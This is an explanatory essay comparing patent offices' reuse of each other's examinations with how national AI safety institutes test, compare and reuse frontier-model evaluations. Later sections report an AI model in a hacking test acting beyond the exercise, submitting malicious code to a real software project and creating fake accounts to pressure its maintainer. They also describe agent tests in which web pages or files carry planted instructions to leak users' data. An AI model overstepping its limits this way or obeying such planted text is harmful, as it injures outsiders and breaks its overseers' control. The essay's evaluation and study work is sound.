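Applicants filed 31,405 Highway requests worldwide in 2024. Of these, 35% relied on American findings, and the American office also received the most requests. The table, from the IP5 Offices' *IP5 PPH metrics* for 2024, gives the average for fast-track applications before the slash and for all applications after it.

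| Office | Months to first letter | Months to final decision | Examiner's letters before the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 2.4 / 9.1 | 6.2 / 12.9 | 0.85 / 1.1 |
| South Korea | 2.6 / 16.1 | 6.2 / 23.1 | 0.75 / 1.2 |
| China | 1.5 / 13.4 | 7.2 / 15.5 | 1.26 / 1.23 |
| United States | 1.5 / 17.6 | 9.6 / 27.7 | 2.4 / 2.7 |

The European Patent Office is missing because the metrics list 6.4 months for both its first letter and its final decision, which is probably a misprint. Its applicants seem to gain less, since their wait for the first letter is about a third shorter than usual.

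The table exaggerates the gain in speed because the offices measure the two waiting times from different starting points. For an ordinary application, they count from when the formalities are complete. For a Highway application, they count from when the office has finished checking the fast-track request, which may be many months later. The USPTO's own comparison for 2024 gives 7.7 months to the first letter for Highway cases and 20.8 for the rest. That difference is still large, but smaller than the table's 1.5 months against 17.6.

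The gain in speed is also weak evidence of reuse, since an office can take any group of applications early if it wants to. The American office recently lengthened the wait for Highway cases through a scheduling decision, with no change in the foreign examiners' work. As the ordinary wait grew from under 15 months in 2020 to over 22, the office decided that Highway cases should wait about half as long as others in the same technology, according to the USPTO's *Patent Prosecution Highway docketing update*. *Slowdown on Patent Prosecution Highway (PPH), But Still Twice As Fast* (2026), by the law firm Miller Johnson, reports that the average Highway wait rose from 7.5 months to 11.

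The number of letters is a better sign of saved work, and it differs little between Highway and ordinary cases. By the USPTO's count, Highway cases averaged 2.2 letters in 2024 and ordinary cases 2.4. Even if reuse accounts for the whole difference, it saved about 1,600 letters over some 8,200 cases, in an office with more than 750,000 applications waiting. Chinese examiners wrote no fewer letters in Highway cases than in ordinary ones.

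Workload is therefore a better explanation for why offices wanted such a scheme than for what the scheme has achieved. Less than 2% of applications at the American office include a Highway request. Examiners can also look up a foreign search report without a request from the applicant. This may well save them more time than the Highway does, but the Highway statistics don't include these lookups.

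### Why the grant rate is higher

The American patent office allowed 75.1% of Patent Prosecution Highway applications in 2024, compared with 61.9% of other applications. It allowed 32.6% of Highway applications in its first letter to the applicant, more than twice the usual share. A plausible explanation is that American examiners trust what their foreign colleagues found.

Examiners might rely on another office's results, but the grant rates would look much the same if they ignored them. In a made-up example, half of all inventions are strong and half are weak, and every examiner in every country allows 90% of the strong ones and 30% of the weak ones. Each office then allows 60% of its applications overall. Out of 1,000 inventions, the first office allows 450 strong ones and 150 weak ones. A second examiner who considers only those 600, and never opens the foreign file, allows 405 of the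 strong ones and 45 of the weak ones, or 75%. Two examiners working in isolation could therefore produce roughly the gap that the American office reports. Real examiners surely do read the file, but we cannot infer from the gap in grant rates how much they rely on it.

Applicants widen the gap further. They choose which applications to send, and they must narrow their claims to what the first office allowed, so they ask for less than applicants who are still seeking broader claims.

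The grant rate also depends on which cases are in the denominator. One set of American statistics for 2024 gives Highway cases a rate of 56.8%, but it counts every case that has had a first letter, including those still pending. Among cases that had ended, the rate is about 96%, which is too high because the easy cases end first.

An office could measure reliance directly by fast-tracking similar twin applications, some with the foreign findings and some without, and recording the examiners' hours. The USPTO lists "outcome studies" with other offices among its next steps.

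### Searching together

Under the Patent Prosecution Highway, one examiner finishes before the next begins. Offices have also tried having examiners from several countries work on one international application at the same time.

The American, European and South Korean offices began the first small trial in 2010. The second ran from October 2011 to September 2012, with eight examiners from each office. The European Patent Office and Republic of Korea's *Evaluation Report on the Collaborative Search and Examination (CS&E) Second Pilot Project* (2013) describes how they worked. One examiner searched as usual, drafted a report, and sent it to a colleague in each of the other two offices with a record of the search strategy (where they had looked and with which terms). The colleagues had a week to comment or add documents, and then the first examiner wrote the final version.

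They completed 137 of the planned 192 applications. When European examiners led, they added documents to the final report in 87% of cases and thought the result better in 92%. The joint report took about one and a half times as long as a European search alone, while three separate searches would have taken about three times as long. So the method saves work if the other offices use the report without searching again.

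European examiners thought they could rely on both another office's search and its assessment in 70% of cases. In the rest, they would have to examine further because patent laws differ. South Korean examiners said they would trust the results in 84% of cases, but in more than half of all cases they would still want a little time for an extra search. These figures are volunteers' predictions of their own behaviour. The European office admitted that the first feedback from the other two offices on possible savings was somewhat contradictory.

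The groups also had everyday problems. Each could go only as fast as its slowest member, and examiners mostly used email because of the time difference. Cooperation improved a good deal once the same people had worked together for a while.

All five large offices joined the third trial, in which applicants chose the applications, and accepted 468 between July 2018 and June 2020. Contributions from examiners in the other four offices added new documents to 70% of the reports and raised the average number of documents from 6.1 to 8.1. More usefully for the applicant, 53% of the reports gained at least one document that might count against a claim. The European Patent Office's *IP5 PCT Collaborative Search and Examination* (2022) warns that extra documents do not by themselves make a better report.

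According to WIPO's *Collaborative Search and Examination (CS&E)*, the lead office took the other offices' views into account but did not explain any disagreements in the final report. Applicants could look up each office's contribution separately.

In a survey, 88% of respondents found the joint search beneficial. But a joint search by five offices costs much more than a search by one, and respondents unwilling to pay the five offices' combined fees outnumbered those willing by two to one. The heads of the offices adopted a final report in June 2023, and the Japan Patent Office's *PCT Collaborative Search and Examination (CS&E) Pilot Project* lists the project as concluded. The joint searches almost certainly produced better evidence than the relay, but the relay is cheap, gives the people who request it something they want, and has continued for twenty years.

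### Britain and the United States test the same models

AI institutes began with something closer to the joint search. In August 2024 the American institute signed its first agreements with developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The AI Security Institute already had a memorandum of understanding with its American counterpart and had started to organise joint testing. Late that year the two institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The tests covered hacking, biology and software development. Each institute ran its own complementary tests, so they divided the work and neither reused the other's results.

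Both have done far more testing since. CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and renegotiated its two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Experts from other parts of the government can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

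The British institute has evaluated more than 30 frontier models and has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, according to an article from CEPA, a Washington think tank. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them. When Anthropic held back its Mythos model in 2026, the institute was the only body outside the United States that could test it, and it published its findings within a week. The article's author holds a Google policy fellowship and is enthusiastic about the institute, though she notes that it cannot impose decisions.

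This arrangement proved fragile in September 2026. The White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their new models to the British testers until American authorities had tested them. A senior official explained that "they’re American companies and this has been our policy". The companies launched the models on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counted this as the second time within a month that Anthropic had withheld a model from the institute. By 11 October the administration had reportedly dropped the request (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) named the American agency, under its new name, as a partner.

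### Could institutes run a relay?

A Highway for model evaluations would need conditions much like those that the patent version relies on:

1. Institutes in different countries run much the same tests on the same models.
2. The second institute can see the first one's evidence as well as its conclusions.
3. The first institute finishes before the second has to start.
4. Developers want institutes to reuse results and will ask them to.
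5. So AI institutes could share work as patent offices do.

The work of the British and American institutes probably overlaps a good deal already. Four developers have agreements with both institutes, and both institutes care about hacking and biological weapons. Repeating a test can still be useful. When examiners from five offices searched for the same invention, they added documents that the first examiner had missed to most reports. Looking for ways around a model's safeguards is also a search, and a second team would probably find some that the first team did not. The waste is mainly in the preparation, because each institute has to build the tasks, get the model running and discover which prompts bring out its full ability.

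A score is therefore of little use to a second institute. It would need the equivalent of the examiner's record of searches, which is the test code, the model's full outputs and a note of which prompts worked and which did not. Z.ai's own prompt raised GLM-5.2's mathematics scores in CAISI's tests, and another institute that received the prompt could start with it. Britain already helps by publishing its methods through Inspect. Some of the American evidence is likely to stay out of reach because it comes from classified tests.

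Timing is a harder problem. President Trump's executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government early access to certain models for up to 30 days before other partners get them. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The British institute estimated in its first year that a light automated round takes one to two weeks, including the report. If that finds something worrying, a more thorough round takes another one to two weeks, and the most intensive tests take several more. Even if "several" means three, all three rounds take at least five weeks, which is longer than the American window.

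A second institute that waited for the first would therefore often start after release. Much of the point of testing early is to get weaknesses fixed before anyone can exploit them, and by then it would be too late. By contrast, the engineer isn't harmed when the Japanese office waits for the American one, because her filing date protects her in the meantime.

Developers have less to gain from reuse than the engineer does, because they can usually decline a second round of tests. CEPA's article warns that companies could face a patchwork of overlapping national tests, and notes that Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have also set up institutes. Developers might become keen on reuse if all those institutes asked to run tests.

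The lesson about grant rates would then apply to AI institutes as well, because a developer that can choose which institute's report to pass on will choose the most favorable one. Patent offices reduce this problem by asking for the cited documents and deciding for themselves. AI institutes could go further and ask for every outside evaluation of the model, including the unfavorable ones.

Rivalry between countries may be a smaller obstacle than it looks. In 2024, 39% of the Patent Prosecution Highway requests at the American office relied on findings from the Chinese office, more than from any other office. The United States can accept this because its own examiners still make the decision. An AI institute could likewise consult a rival country's evidence and make its own decision, if the rival were willing to share it.

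### Millions of applications and a few dozen models

Patent offices receive millions of applications a year. If developers released 40 frontier models in a year and all ten members of the Network tested each one, they would run 400 evaluations, 360 of them repeats. Applicants file that many Highway requests in a little over four days.

But a single evaluation takes a team far longer than a patent application takes an examiner. At two weeks each, 40 models would keep one team busy for 80 weeks, so a small institute could not evaluate them all alone. Scarce staff therefore create some pressure to share results, but less than a patent backlog does, because no applicant is waiting to complain when an institute skips a model.

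Short testing windows create stronger pressure, but toward working side by side, as the British and American institutes did in late 2024, rather than using each other's results. One institute might test for hacking and the other for biology. As with joint patent searches, a slow partner would delay the work, which would also have to follow a schedule that the developer sets and can change. The September episode also suggests that a government under time pressure may prefer to test first and alone.

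AI institutes lack, above all, the pressure that applicants put on patent offices. That pressure could develop first in Europe, where the EU's code of practice already calls for developers to provide reports and use outside evaluators. If the EU's AI Office accepted evidence from the institutes in London or Washington, a developer that had just been tested there would have the same reason as the brake engineer to send the results on.

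## How often patent offices and AI evaluators agree

Reusing another office's findings saves the most work when both offices would have reached the same answer. Twin applications, which are filed at two offices for the same invention, show how often this happens. When one office grants the patent and the other refuses it, the offices may require different levels of inventiveness, or one of the examiners may have made a mistake. Economists can separate these causes, at least on average over many inventions. AI institutes have seldom tested the same model independently, so there is much less evidence about how closely they agree.

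### Seventy thousand inventions at three offices

Jensen, Palangkaraya and Webster (2005), in *Patent Application Outcomes across the Trilateral Patent Offices*, followed 70,473 inventions that already had American patents and whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan. The first filings dated from 1990 to 1995, and they looked up the outcomes in late 2004. They kept only inventions with a single application at each office, so that all three offices were examining the same invention. They started from American grants because data on refused American applications did not exist for those years.

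Among the cases that an office had decided, the EPO refused 5% and the Japanese office 25%. Both offices had decided on 34,607 inventions, which divide as follows:

| | Japan granted | Japan refused |
|---|---|---|
| **Europe granted** | 26,456 (76%) | 7,024 (20%) |
| **Europe refused** | 688 (2%) | 439 (1%) |

The two offices agreed on about 78% of inventions that a third office had already approved. Among the inventions they disagreed on, one office refused ten for every one the other refused. If the offices had been equally strict and disagreed only through carelessness, each would have refused about as many of the other's grants.

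More than half of the inventions are missing from this table. Applicants in Japan then had seven years to decide whether to request an examination, and about 30% of applications there lapsed, nearly all without being examined. In Europe, a fifth of applications were still undecided. Jensen and colleagues suggest that some of these very old cases could be treated as refusals. If we count all of them that way, agreement falls to about 72%.

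How often the offices disagreed also varied by technology. Of the inventions that both the American and European offices had patented, the Japanese office refused 7% in biotechnology and 18% in optics.

The same three economists looked for causes in a companion paper, Palangkaraya, Jensen and Webster (2005), *Determinants of International Patent Examination Outcomes*. The main factors were the quality of the invention, who the applicant was and whether the inventor lived locally. They also describe an exercise in which the three offices assessed six hypothetical claims to DNA fragments. The European and Japanese offices each found that four of the six lacked an inventive step, while the American office passed all six. The offices disagreed because they applied different thresholds for an inventive step, not because any of them had misread a document.

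### A strict office, a lenient office and some luck

Most real cases are harder to read. De Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues (2016), in *Low-Quality Patents in the Eye of the Beholder*, built a statistical model to tell the two causes apart. It assumes that every invention has a certain merit, which is the same wherever the owner applies and which nobody can observe directly. Each office has its own threshold. An examiner's judgement also contains some chance, such as a document the examiner happened to miss or a generous mood. The office grants the patent when

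merit + chance ≥ threshold.

The model assumes that chance affects each examiner independently and follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The full model also adjusts the threshold for four features of an application: whether the applicant is local, whether it was the first filing, whether it came through the Patent Cooperation Treaty, and how many claims it has.

In this model, a mistake is a decision that differs from the one merit and threshold alone would have produced, whether or not the threshold is sensible.

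Take some invented numbers. The brake has a merit of 1.5, a lenient office has a threshold of 1, and a strict office has a threshold of 2. The lenient office refuses the brake only if chance takes away more than 0.5, which happens 31% of the time. The strict office grants it only if chance adds at least 0.5, which also happens 31% of the time. That gives four possible outcomes:

| Lenient office | Strict office | How often | Who made a mistake |
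|---|---|---|---|
| Grants | Refuses | 48% | Neither |
| Grants | Grants | 21% | The strict office |
| Refuses | Refuses | 21% | The lenient office |
| Refuses | Grants | 10% | Both |

When an invention's merit lies between the two offices' thresholds, the offices disagree more than half the time, and usually both have applied their own standard correctly. When they agree, one of them has misapplied its standard, so agreement is a poor sign of accuracy for these inventions. By contrast, an invention with a merit of 5 would get a patent from both offices almost every time.

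Now suppose that both offices had a threshold of 1. They would still disagree about the brake 43% of the time, but each would be the one to refuse it in half of those cases. We therefore need many disagreements to tell whether two offices' thresholds differ, because a difference makes one office refuse more often than the other, while chance splits the refusals about evenly. De Rassenfosse and colleagues estimated all the merits and thresholds together from the pattern of grants and refusals. Only the differences between thresholds matter, so they set the Chinese office's at zero and measured the others relative to it.

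### Thresholds at the five largest offices

Their data covered 408,133 inventions that applicants had filed at two or more of the five largest offices between 2000 and 2006, with just over a million applications in all. They excluded applications that an applicant had split or merged. They counted a withdrawal from the EPO as a refusal if it followed a search report with X or Y documents, which count against a claim.

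For 31% of the inventions, at least one office granted a patent and at least one refused it. The last four columns below are percentages of the patents each office granted. The first is the share that another office refused, and the other three break that share down by cause.

| Office | Applications granted (%) | Threshold | Refused elsewhere | Other offices stricter | This office erred | Another office erred |
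|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 96.3 | 0 | 26.9 | 16.8 | 0.2 | 9.9 |
| United States | 91.4 | 0.90 | 25.2 | 19.2 | 1.2 | 4.8 |
| South Korea | 84.4 | 1.21 | 25.7 | 14.2 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
| EPO | 76.8 | 1.84 | 21.3 | 10.5 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Japan | 72.2 | 2.40 | 13.9 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 2.7 |

The offices' thresholds are far apart. An otherwise average application with a merit of 2 would have about an 86% chance of a patent in the United States and 34% in Japan. According to the model, about two-thirds of the inventions with conflicting decisions involve no mistake.

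De Rassenfosse and colleagues say that up to 19% of an office's patents would have failed in Japan, the strictest office. The 19% is the American figure, and the true share could be higher because the estimate counts only actual refusals and about a third of the American applications had no matching application in Japan.

Up to 10% of an office's patents fall below its own standard, and Japan has the highest share. Many inventions have a merit close to Japan's high threshold, where a little luck can change the result, so the high share isn't evidence that its examiners are careless. Few inventions fall below China's threshold, so Chinese examiners had little chance to grant a patent by mistake, though they could still wrongly refuse one. American examiners wrongly refused about 5% of applications and wrongly granted about 1%.

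An office's threshold also depends on who is applying. For European applicants who had first filed elsewhere, such as at a national office, the EPO's threshold was effectively 1.36 lower, which is more than the gap between the EPO and the American office. This lower threshold may reflect bias, but local applicants may also try harder in their home market and know its patent system better.

The journal version (de Rassenfosse, Griffiths and colleagues, 2021) reports the same main result. At each of the five offices, fewer than 10% of granted patents fall below the office's own standard, and the share is again highest in Japan.

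### What the model can miss

The model can detect a mistake only where offices disagreed. If all of them wrongly granted a patent, the model counts those decisions as correct. This matters because examiners read each other's work. Palangkaraya and colleagues raise the possibility that slower offices follow faster ones to save effort. If a Japanese examiner copied an American mistake, the matching decisions would look independent, and the estimated error rate would be too low. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that the Patent Prosecution Highway could spread a wrong decision in this way.

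The model also gives each office a single threshold for all technologies, a simplification that pushes the estimate up. If Japan's office is consistently strict about optics and lenient about biotechnology, as the earlier study hints, the model will attribute some of that consistency to chance.

Other methods give quite different estimates. In 2011 Palangkaraya, Jensen and Webster used later citations to measure how inventive a patent was, and estimated that the American office had wrongly granted 9.8% of a sample from the 1990s. The newer model's estimate is 1.2%. Courts have found higher rates of invalidity. One review of 299 litigated American patents found half of them invalid, and in appeals at Germany's Federal Patent Court between 2000 and 2012 the rate was 75%. But only about one American patent in a thousand goes to trial. Those patents are usually doubtful, and the challenger has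 a strong reason to find prior art that no examiner would have had time to look for.

I put more weight on the ranking of the offices than on the error rates. The ranking follows from the lopsided pattern of disagreements, which the 2005 study also found in older data without using a model. The error rates depend on hard-to-check assumptions about examiners' independence.

### Three institutes test one model

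The closest equivalent to a twin application in AI evaluation is a pilot exercise that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes ran in late 2024. The Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise, in which the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B and recorded the choices they made. Results can be compared on two of the three benchmarks, since only the American institute reported results on the third.

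The first, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, and the American and Singaporean institutes used the same eight. But Singapore got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes shared their code and reviewed the model's answers together. They traced the gap to limits on answer length and to differences in how their software picked out the final number. After the fix, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

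The second, SQuAD 2.0, tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text does not answer, to see whether the model makes something up. The British institute scored the model at 73.3, the Singaporean institute at 77.5 and the American institute at 82.7. The institutes had prompted the model differently, and this time none had made a mistake. The British and Singaporean institutes gave basic instructions, and the Singaporean institute added four examples. The American institute asked for step-by-step reasoning and spent extra time improving its prompt.

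The causes of these gaps resemble the two in the patent model, error and differing thresholds. Singapore's first mathematics score was an error, which the institutes corrected once they found the cause. The reading scores differ because the institutes used different methods. Method works rather like a threshold, since an institute that always puts more effort into its prompts will tend to report higher scores for every model. The pilot covered only one model and two benchmarks, compared with the economists' 408,133 inventions, so it is too small to show how large either effect usually is.

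Unlike the economists, who could only infer that some examiner had made a mistake, the institutes could check the logs to see what went wrong.

### Agents in nine languages

The second exercise, in early 2025, tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, lists imperfect translations and subjective scoring among the lessons from the exercise. Singapore ran all the language tests, so they could not show whether another institute would have got the same result.

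The third and largest exercise tested AI agents in two strands (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

Singapore led the strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. The strand used 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin and Telugu. In some tasks, the user openly asked for something harmful. In others, the request was innocent, but a file or web page the agent opened contained a planted instruction, for example to send the user's private data to a stranger. In a third group, the request was innocent but easy to handle badly, such as posting a batch of messages when one contained a password.

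Of the two models that worked as agents, the larger behaved safely in about 46% of tasks on average and the smaller in about 23%. Human markers read what each agent had done and marked it pass or fail, and two other models acted as automated judges. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the humans on 15 to 36% of tasks and the other on 23 to 41%.

The judges were usually more lenient than the human markers. Some disagreements came from different thresholds. When an agent began a malicious task and then stopped to ask the user for more details, human markers failed it because it had already started, while some judges passed it because it had not finished. Other disagreements look like plain errors, as when a judge noted that the agent had started the task but still recorded an outright refusal.

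But neither judge had one fixed threshold. Both were stricter than the humans in Mandarin. In Farsi, one was mostly too lenient on fraud but more often too strict on leaks. A government could not correct such a judge's scores by adding the same few points to each.

Britain led the strand on hacking. Its institute, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models on puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text, often by breaking a code or exploiting a flaw. They used two sets of puzzles, Intercode with 79 and Cybench with 40, and gave the models ten attempts at each puzzle.

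Repeated attempts at the same task directly measure how much chance affects a model's results. Patent offices almost never measure this, because they do not give the same application to ten examiners. Of the 79 Intercode puzzles, one model solved 39 on some attempts but not on others, and the other model did so on 45. A single attempt would therefore have given a score that depended partly on chance. The uncertainty shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

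Some failures had little to do with the models. A search of the Intercode transcripts for phrases such as "timeout" and "service unavailable" found signs of software faults in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave the wrong file name, which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. The search was crude, though, and a more capable model could have worked around many of the faults, so only some of the flagged attempts would have succeeded without them.

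The teams also changed one setting at a time. Rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect on success. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose its next word more randomly, significantly lowered one model's success rate and left the other's about the same. The sensitive model is Model E in the detailed results but Model F in the closing summary. The detailed results are more likely to be right, because the report explains that Model F had other settings that limited the variety of its answers.

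### Why the exercise does not measure agreement between institutes

None of these percentages measures how often two institutes would reach the same result. The 15 to 41% range compares people with software. In the fraud and leaks strand, Singapore ran the main tests once, and the other institutes mostly marked answers in the languages their staff knew. France and South Korea ran their own variations, but with different models or settings. In the hacking strand, the three teams first ran the same baseline to check that their set-ups matched, but the report pools their results instead of listing each team's scores. The organisers mainly aimed to improve test methods, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

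Several institutes looked at the English answers, which allows a small comparison. The chapter on Japanese gives pass rates from Japan's staff, and Australia's chapter on Mandarin gives English pass rates for what appear to be the same answers. In nine of the ten groups of tasks, the totals differ by at most one task. In the tenth, Japan's pass rate is 28% (seven of 25) and Australia's is 12% (three of 25). Australia's chapter attributes most of the failures in that group to agents that stopped midway or could not use their tools, so the markers may have disagreed about whether an agent that breaks down has behaved safely. Even where the totals match, the markers may have disagreed on individual tasks in ways that cancelled out.

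South Korea's staff compared marks for 239 tasks in English and in Korean translation. The marks matched on 180 tasks. The agent passed only in English on 50 and only in Korean on nine. In the patent data, a similarly lopsided split suggested a difference in thresholds. Here, the agent wrote a new answer in each language, so it may actually have behaved less safely in Korean.

### Should AI institutes agree more than patent offices?

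On the face of it, the patent studies are good news for AI institutes:

1. Patent offices disagree mainly because their thresholds differ.
2. An AI institute can report a score without applying a threshold.
3. Institutes can find and correct errors by running a test again.
4. So institutes that test the same model should agree more closely than patent offices do.

The first premise is sound for the five largest offices, with the reservations above about how the model separates thresholds from chance.

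The second fails in practice because evaluators make choices that act like thresholds before they calculate any score. They decide how much effort to put into prompts and whether an agent that starts a harmful task and then hesitates has failed. Suppose three governments had agreed to act on any model that scored 80 or more on SQuAD 2.0. Llama 3.1 would have crossed that line in the American test but not in the other two.

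The third premise is the strongest. The institutes found the fault in the mathematics test within weeks, while a patent office may never learn that its examiner missed the car manual. But the institutes started looking because three scores for the same model did not match, and they could find the cause because they shared their code and logs. An institute working alone would have had no reason to doubt a score of 89.9%.

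The conclusion therefore holds only for institutes that use closely matched methods and open their records to each other. If each institute keeps its own method, as each patent office keeps its own threshold, knowing how far their scores usually differ may not be enough to compare them, because the difference can vary from model to model. Suppose that one institute scores three models at 80, 60 and 40, and another scores them at 74, 54 and 49. The second institute is six points lower on the first two models, which suggests a steady difference in method, but nine points higher on the third. It may have made an error, or its prompts may happen to suit that model.

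The second explanation may be right, since the same change in temperature hurt one model's performance and not the other's. If so, two institutes' scores would not differ by a fixed amount that a third could correct for, and even their rankings of models might differ. To find out how large the problem is, institutes would have to test a range of models and publish their scores before conferring.

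## A fixed patent application and a changing AI model

The institutes that tested Llama 3.1 could be sure they all had the same model, because Meta had published it for anyone to download. With most frontier models, an institute depends on the developer to tell it which model it is testing. Patent offices don't have this problem. When one office reuses another's search, it assumes that every office, at any later date, judges the same text against the same body of prior art.

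### How patent law keeps an application still

Article 123(2) of the European Patent Convention forbids applicants to add to the content of an application after filing it, and US law likewise forbids "new matter". Suppose the brake engineer discovers in month 20 that a strip of nickel-titanium alloy locks the wedge faster than her original strip. She can still narrow her claims to the wedge with the heat strip, because she described both on the first day, but she cannot add the alloy. To protect the alloy strip, she has to file a new application with a new date. In Europe, her first application, which WIPO published soon after month 18, is prior art against the new one.

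The date is fixed too, so a brake that a rival displays after the engineer's first filing never counts against hers. A court that hears a challenge to the patent 15 years later has to ask what a skilled person would have found obvious on that date. A search report can therefore be incomplete, but later inventions do not make it out of date. For example, the scooter catalogue that the Japanese examiner found was already public when the American examiner searched.

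The premise is only approximately true. The engineer may amend her claims differently at each office, which is why the Patent Prosecution Highway requires the claims to correspond. Countries also disagree about some prior art, for example when only one of them allows a grace period. But an examiner can see these differences on paper and allow for them.

For an AI institute to reuse another's result as safely, the following would have to hold:

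1. Both institutes have the same model, with the same instructions, safeguards and tools around it.
2. They test it with equally good questions and equal effort.
3. The model behaves in the test as it does in use.
4. None of this changes before somebody relies on the result.
5. So one institute's result holds for another institute at a later date.

### The same name, a different model

Developers often keep working on a model without renaming it. UK AISI measures hacking ability partly with cyber ranges, simulated company networks that a model has to attack in many steps. One range, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours. In 2026 the institute tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Anthropic's Mythos Preview on it. The earlier one finished the range in three of ten attempts and the later one finished it in six of ten, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes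 the first AI model*.

With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could be luck. But UK AISI had reported that the earlier checkpoint could not complete a second range, Cooling Tower, and the later one solved it in three of ten attempts. Whether "Mythos Preview" could carry out that attack therefore depended on which checkpoint the institute had received.

Some changes come without announcement. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, checked 189 online access points to models every hour for more than four months and found 37 likely changes at 29 of them. From outside, they couldn't tell whether a company had altered the model or only the hardware and software that ran it, but either can change a model's answers.

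A model's behaviour also depends on its system prompt, the standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. Chauvin and colleagues count three incidents in 2025 in which users of X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two and a faulty update for the third. A test run the week before any of these incidents would have been a poor guide to how Grok behaved during it.

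Products built on identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training, can still have different safeguards. Anthropic sells one model under two names. Fable is for everyone, while Mythos is for vetted customers and has looser safeguards in biology and hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1 reports that Fable now lets all its users look for security flaws in source code. An institute that had measured Fable's refusals in June would have had to measure them again in September, even if the weights had not changed.

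Test results also depend on the tools a model is given. In July 2026 the British institute set Mythos 5 a hacking puzzle with internet access and with Anthropic's hacking safeguards turned off. In 9 of 43 runs the model took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute no longer provides internet access by default. If it repeated the test under the new rule, the model could not reach anyone outside, and the count of such incidents would fall even if the model had not improved. Tools mattered less in the hacking puzzles in the Network's third exercise.

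### Effort, budgets and worn-out questions

Evaluators who agree on the questions can still get very different scores from the same model, and the Network's advice on elicitation leaves them a good deal of discretion. Scores depend partly on how long evaluators let the model work, which they usually limit in tokens, the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI far larger budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers instead of one. In half the runs, the model received feedback after each attempt on whether its answer was right or, on the medical benchmark, its score.

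| Benchmark | Usual token limit | Limit in the study | Gain from the larger limit (points) | Score with many answers, relative to one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 1.71 |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 1.11 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 1.19 |
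| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.27 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 1.40 |

The mathematics figure comes from only 12 problems, and its margin of error is nearly as wide as the gain. The last column is generous because the study counted a problem as solved if any of the answers was right, and someone without an answer key could not always pick out the right one. This way of counting is more realistic for the abilities that most worry governments, such as hacking, because a hacker can try each attack and see whether it works.

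No single correction would turn a low-budget score into a high-budget one, because the gain ranges from almost nothing to 12 points and depends on the model. In the Network's third exercise, a much larger budget barely helped one model on the harder set of hacking puzzles, according to *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026). McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually gain more from large budgets. An institute that keeps its old budget limit so that scores stay comparable may therefore underestimate each new model by more than the last.

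Test questions also become less useful as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not find the upper limit of the model's ability without writing harder ones. An institute that later reused those 38 tasks would learn little about a stronger model.

Leaked questions spoil a test less obviously, because the score still looks informative. If a developer's training data contain the answers, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Outsiders seldom know what a model was trained on, so it is hard to say how common this is. GLM-5.2's weaker result on CAISI's private software benchmark is consistent with leaked questions, though Z.ai may simply have chosen tests that suited its model.

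### Models that recognise a test

A drum brake works the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. After the July incident, UK AISI built 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out how often other models would attack outsiders. Each exercise gave a model a legitimate target, a summary of earlier failed attempts, and an opportunity to slip malicious code to someone uninvolved, such as the maintainer of a piece of free software. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reported the results in October.

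*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 tried to deliver the malicious code in 60% of runs. Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released less than three months later, tried in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 never did. On those figures, Anthropic had almost solved the problem.

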